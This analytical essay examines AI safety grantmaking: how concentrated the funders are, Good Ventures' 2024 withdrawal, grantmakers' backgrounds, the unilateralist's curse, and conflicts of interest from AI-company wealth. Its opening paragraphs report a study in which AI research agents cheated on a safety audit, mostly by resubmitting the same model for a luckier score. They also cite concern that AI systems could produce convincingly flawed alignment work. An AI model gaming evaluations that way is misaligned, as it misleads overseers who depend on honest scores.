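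In the August study, Chen and colleagues also had a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both scores cover only the ten behaviours, so they don't show that the agents nearly matched Anthropic's full safety training.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating. Anyone offering a prize for the best score on a public test should expect people to try the same tricks.

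The main limitation is that all ten behaviours already had tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Irving and three co-authors argue that much alignment research has no such test and is hard for people to supervise. Even AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the research could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that nobody notices, and developers would wrongly believe their next model was safe. Irving's own organisation, Resolution, plans to use AI heavily, so it will have to solve this problem too.

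The cost difference is still large enough to matter to funders. Chen and colleagues put an agent at about $4 an hour and paid human researchers $150. The $4 excludes the cost of training the models. Anthropic's earlier figure of $22 an hour includes it, so it is a better basis for a budget. Suppose our three researchers cost $150,000 each, leaving $50,000 of their $500,000 for computing. At $22 an hour, they can afford about 2,300 agent-hours. With two researchers, they could afford about 9,100.

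Whether they should make that trade depends on whether a person or an automated test checks the results. Suppose a result costs $1,000 to produce and takes a person 20 hours to check, at $150 an hour. If agents cut the cost of producing it by 90%, the total falls by less than a quarter, from $4,000 to $3,100. If an automated test can do the checking, the same cut lowers the total by nearly 90%.

If the results generalise, funders should shift a lot of money from salaries to computing in grants for problems with good tests, and pay for more people who can recognise mistakes in grants for other problems. They should also pay to build several independent tests of each behaviour, because when the agents optimised for only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Until it is clear how far the results generalise, funders could let grantees move money between salaries and computing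 without permission. Coefficient already encourages its grantees to consider bigger computing budgets.

An independent repeat of the study would also be cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours at $22 an hour each would cost about $5,300, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. A BlueDot Rapid Grant could pay for a test of one behaviour, and a test by people who don't work for the company that sells the model would be useful.

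### Matching the grant to the work

The table shows where each kind of support fits best.

| Form | Kind of work | Kind of applicant | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Tools, tests and studies with a clear product | A team whose skills reviewers can check | The plan goes out of date |
| Several years' support for a person | Open questions that may change with new models | A researcher with a record of choosing good problems | Paying for success that would have happened anyway |
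| Fast small grant | First experiments, events, urgent costs | Newcomers, or experts in an emergency | Too little to live on for long |
| Organisation grant | Work that needs a large, lasting team | Leaders who can hire and manage | Locking in one agenda |
| Prize or retroactive payment | Problems with an agreed test, or tools already in use | People with a salary or savings | Excluding everyone who can't wait |
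| Computing credits | Experiments on models | Academics and students with an income | Dependence on one company's products |

The same people may need several of these in turn. Our three researchers could use a $20,000 rapid grant to run a pilot while they keep their jobs, then include the results in their application for the $500,000. If the pilot fails, they have lost a few weekends, and the larger funder avoids spending $500,000 on the full project. If it succeeds and they get the larger grant, changing direction sensibly during the year it covers would give the funder a good reason to offer them three years of support with fewer restrictions.

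## What happens when a few funders make most of the decisions?

A researcher who moves from a small grant to a large one and then to multi-year support may depend on the same funder at more than one stage. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety through 2024. The estimate excludes private grants, which 80,000 Hours thinks add little.

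Manifund's table of 1 November 2026 allows a rough update. Coefficient made 72% of the known grants in 2025 and expects to make $1 billion of the $1.85 billion total for 2026, or 54%. One way to measure concentration is to ask how many equal-sized funders would be just as concentrated. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the money, the answer is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

Applying this to every funder in that table with a known figure gives 1.8 funders for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The 2026 figure depends on how much funders other than Coefficient plan to give, and some of those amounts are only guesses. If they give half of the $850 million that Manifund expects from them, Coefficient's share will be 70%. Neither year's figure includes what companies and governments spend on their own research.

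The number of funders also differs from the number of donors, because one donor can give through several funders. Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, provided 46% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Outside evaluators recommended where that money should go, so more people were judging grants even though the donor was the same.

### How one funder's choices spread

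Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a good line of research. If one funder has most of the money, the research has a 20% chance of losing most of its possible support. With five equal funders who judge independently, that chance falls to about 6%, because at least three would have to dismiss it.

One funder's staffing can matter a lot to technical safety research. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), conceded that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants for a year or two. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), based on a few hours' review of its public grants in October 2024, found $28 million for technical safety so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of it, leaving about $9 million for everything else, around 80% less than in 2022.

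That count was incomplete, since Coefficient later put its technical grants for 2024 at $46 million. Favaloro also said his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund, so a lack of staff may not explain the whole drop. But other funders would have struggled to fill the gap. Longview, the second-largest funder in 2025, directed at most about $30 million in all of 2024.

A large funder also influences what people propose. 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a grantmaker's suggestion, even one the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about. If most of a field depends on one funder, a passing remark can change several organisations' plans. The funder then receives proposals that reflect its own views, and may think the applicants reached them independently.

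Concentrated funding can also affect whether other funders appear. Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Commons, said Open Philanthropy had declined to support his earlier work on attracting other donors and discouraged him from doing it. A reader objected that Jaan Tallinn was already funding grants through these projects, so Open Philanthropy's money wouldn't have made the field much more diverse. Moskovitz regretted the lost time, accepted much of the responsibility, and has since put money into Lightcone Commons.

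### When Good Ventures withdrew

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient, which Tuna chairs.

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it had expanded too fast for its leaders, who had to put a lot of time and energy into each new cause, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was not criticising the grantees. It also acknowledged that it was very likely leaving valuable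 work unfunded.

In an online discussion, Moskovitz said that people were wrong to attribute all this to fear of bad publicity. He said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, and did not want to fund things he disagreed with. He had once proposed giving money to an independent regrantor, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. For example, people in San Francisco blamed him after a group he had funded for unrelated work supported a controversial district attorney.

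The announcement did not list the sub-causes, but grantees and readers pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* describes the effect on Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but the organisation's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The organisation also raised some money for its work on AI sentience, but got no long-term commitments.

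If a large donor cuts its giving by a small percentage, a small field can lose most of its funding. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year, according to a commenter who cited its website. Five percent of that is $30 million, which could easily be most of the funding for several obscure research topics.

By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to fund work on AI's moral status again, after researchers in the area had gone about 16 months without its support. In the NIH data, junior staff left after funding gaps of a month or more, so some of the people who lost their funding in 2024 may have left by then.

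Good Ventures also limited what it would fund in AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He thought this made little difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and his team had found few good projects. A commenter replied that people may not start these projects if they know the largest donor won't fund them. If so, the restriction partly caused the shortage, so the shortage doesn't show that the restriction is harmless. Good Ventures relaxed this limit too in 2025, case by case.

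Open Philanthropy's leaders said that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk, and sped up their search for other donors. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached its founders' preferred rate of spending. It is unclear how much the donor base had broadened by then. A commenter estimated that Good Ventures still provided 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024. lukeprog said this was wrong, especially for his own AI policy team, but gave no alternative figure.

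### What a large funder can do better

Staff at a large funder have the advantage of seeing many projects at once. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a board member might learn how one organisation works from the inside, while a grantmaker can learn this about ten. Someone who has read five proposals on related problems can tell which two teams should work together. Grantees may also tell a trusted funder about a failed experiment or a dispute between founders that they would leave out of a public application.

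A large funder can also support an expensive project more easily. Coefficient confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution would probably have needed much longer to raise that sum from eight funders giving $20 million each, and any one of them could have delayed the others.

Finally, a single funder avoids repeated investigations. In the earlier example, investigating a $3 million grant took 100 hours, each worth $1,500. If five funders each do this separately, the extra 400 hours cost $600,000, or 20% of the grant. The applicant also has to answer the same questions five times. Funders can avoid some of this by sharing their findings, but if they all rely on one investigation, they will all repeat its mistakes.

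Smaller funders can still notice work that a large one misses. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the fund was the first to support Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders were sceptical of communication outside academic papers. If those funders had controlled all the grant money, Miles would have had to find support elsewhere or make the videos unpaid.

### Do the funders' staff have the right experience?

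A large funder's knowledge is only useful if its staff can judge what they see. Jason Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that most AI safety grantmakers come from research and therefore favour it over political advocacy. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass AI safety laws. It ran out of money and stopped operating that year, after all five funders he criticised had rejected it. He was therefore not neutral, but he explained his method in enough detail for others to check it.

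Green-Lowe read the online biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as a political expert if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a political position. He didn't count research on AI policy, and he gave partial credit for less experience.

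| Background | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly political | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| About a year in politics | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **31** | **5** | **19** |

This gives 3.8 researchers for every political expert. The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls, which seem to include jobs Longview had not yet filled. It would fall to 2.2 if all five were counted as political experts and rise to 8.6 if they were all counted as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but Green-Lowe left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators, whose backgrounds he couldn't check.

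He also estimated that US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and inferred that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. The similar ratios give this some support, but the imbalance could have other causes. Open Philanthropy said in its rejection email that it had little money for lobbying groups, partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. It also doubted the Center for AI Policy's political skills. Green-Lowe might reply that people without political experience are poor judges of those skills.

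Green-Lowe found nobody on these AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also criticised the lack of written scoring rubrics. In his earlier job, he ran competitions for homelessness funding in which applicants knew the rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. The Long-Term Future Fund scored proposals from −5 to +5 and had recently required an average of 2.9, but each score was a single overall judgement. Green-Lowe wanted funders to score several criteria separately and explain any decision that went against the total.

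Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but he felt none answered his main arguments. One grantmaker worried that applicants would do things just to score points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Another doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, although Green-Lowe had found several foundations that publish theirs. A third said public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

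One commenter defended Open Philanthropy's hiring, arguing that its relevant teams had only about ten people, who needed many other skills and could ask outside experts about politics. Green-Lowe replied that many of those experts were policy researchers too, and that it is easier to ignore an adviser than a colleague. Another commenter agreed that someone with advocacy experience should have a say in political decisions, but saw nothing wrong with making quick, informal bets when time is short. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist by June.

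Green-Lowe's case for hiring people with political experience is stronger than his case for rubrics. Published criteria would help applicants, but NIH reviewers score applications against set criteria and still disagree. Reviewers can use a rubric to score an advocacy group on how many officials it met, but not to determine whether the law it wants would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says that tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

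### When any one funder can say yes

Having many independent funders is also risky, because well-meant projects can do harm. If most funders reject a project for a good reason, the applicant can keep asking until one misses the problem or disagrees about it. Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the member who acts is often the one who most overestimated the benefits.

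Suppose each of five funders wrongly approves a harmful project 10% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Good projects benefit in the same way. The table assumes that each funder also wrongly rejects 40% of good projects.

| Funders who judge independently | Good project gets no funding | Harmful project gets funding |
|---|---|---|
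| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 65% |
| 5, if a project needs two approvals | 9% | 8% |

If at least two of five funders must approve a grant, they are less likely than a single funder to fund a bad project or reject a good one. But this takes more investigation, which would be excessive for most small grants. A failed interpretability experiment mostly wastes money, so there is little reason to stop one enthusiastic funder from paying for it. A second approval makes more sense for a political campaign that could provoke a backlash or research that could help someone build a weapon.

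Funders sometimes disagree about which projects are harmful. One anonymous grantmaker who joined Lightcone Commons in 2026 thinks funding interpretability is mostly harmful, because understanding models will help developers make them more powerful before it helps make them safe. Many other funders support interpretability as a standard part of AI safety. If every funder could veto such work, the few who consider it harmful would stop it.

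Real funders' judgements also aren't fully independent, since many funders ask the same experts. This makes it less likely that any of them will approve a harmful project by mistake, but more likely that they will all reject the same good one.

### Should funders share reasons for rejection?

A funder can protect itself against the unilateralist's curse by finding out what other funders thought of a project. 80,000 Hours says that working out why others passed on it is part of a grantmaker's job.

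Suppose that 10% of proposals are harmful and the rest are good. At the error rates in the table, a funder approves 60% of good proposals and 10% of harmful ones. Before review, the odds that a proposal is good are 9 to 1. A funder's approval raises them to 9 × (0.6/0.1), or 54 to 1, so the chance that an approved proposal is harmful is under 2%.

Now suppose it learns that four other funders investigated the proposal and rejected it. They reject 40% of good proposals and 90% of harmful ones, so the odds become

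54 × (0.4/0.9)⁴ ≈ 2.1 to 1.

The chance that the project is harmful is now 32%, high enough to justify another look. But if the other four rejected it because they were too busy or had spent their budgets, the chance is still under 2%.

Some grantmakers think they can learn very little from earlier rejections. An anonymous grantmaker says that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones. This may well be true of small projects that no large funder had time to examine.

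Sharing rejections can also harm people whom one funder misjudged. If each of five funders has a 40% chance of rejecting a good project, the project has about a 1% chance of getting nothing when they judge separately, but a 40% chance when the other four copy the first. The damage can last for years if the first funder passed on a false rumour about the applicant, who may never learn why nobody else will fund them.

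Funders can reduce this risk by sharing specific facts instead of overall verdicts. The next funder can check a statement like "The applicant could not explain how the team would secure the data", and the applicant may have fixed the problem since. "We had concerns" gives the next funder almost no information but may still put it off. Like reviewers on a panel, the next funder should write down its own view before reading anyone else's. Applicants need a chance to respond to serious accusations, unless this would expose someone who spoke in confidence.

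### Money from AI companies

Wealth from AI companies may soon make Coefficient less dominant. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, controls hundreds of billions of dollars.

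Five percent of the lower estimate would give AI safety $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Five percent of the upper estimate would be $5 billion, more than the total that 80,000 Hours thinks philanthropists had given to AI safety by mid-2026. These sums depend on share prices, and the donors may prefer other causes.

A funder also has a conflict of interest if it owns shares in an AI company. Suppose a foundation holds $200 billion of a company's shares and gives $250 million a year to safety research. If one of its grantees shows that the company's latest model is dangerous and the shares fall by 1%, the foundation loses $2 billion, eight times its annual safety budget. Even if nobody at the foundation threatens them, researchers may choose to study a competitor's model, or a problem that doesn't embarrass anyone.

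Company employees who donate their own shares have a similar conflict. They may also know more than outside donors about which research would be useful, much as NIH reviewers were better at judging work in their own area even though they were biased towards it. A safety researcher at Anthropic could be a very good judge of a new training method, but a poor choice to decide whether to fund a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of Anthropic.

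One safeguard already in use is to pool company money with money from other funders. OpenAI provided about 21% of the Alignment Project's money, and a government institute runs the competition. But the companies that contribute may also score applications, so they aren't fully separated from the funding decisions. The separation is weaker still at the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body runs.

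Having several funders is another protection. Redwood Research has more than $70 million coming from Coefficient, so it can publish bad news about an AI company without relying on that company to pay next year's salaries. This protection would be weaker if Redwood's other funders also owned shares in AI companies.

Some organisations refuse money that would create a conflict of interest. According to a commenter on lukeprog's posts, the Alignment Research Center avoided Open Philanthropy's money for this reason for a time. Refusing is the simplest protection, but an organisation needs other funding to do it.

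Rules about personal relationships help less, because they cover a grantmaker who wants to help a friend but not a donor who would lose money if the research went well. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund explained that grantmakers there recuse themselves if an applicant is their romantic partner, and usually if the applicant is a housemate, employer or close friend. They disclose weaker ties.

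It is hard to tell from outside whether donors' interests silence anyone. lukeprog shared a list of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies, because some readers doubted that this was common. The list mistakenly included journalists from Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. The other examples show that criticism was possible, but no list can include the criticism that people decided not to publish. Open Philanthropy's grantees also had less reason to hold back than people who depend on the OpenAI Foundation would, because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company.

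Hundreds of new donors from AI companies could make funding less concentrated if they choose grants themselves. But many will be too busy to investigate grants and will ask an adviser such as Longview or Coefficient instead. If 300 Anthropic employees all follow the same three advisers, they will add at most three independent judgements.
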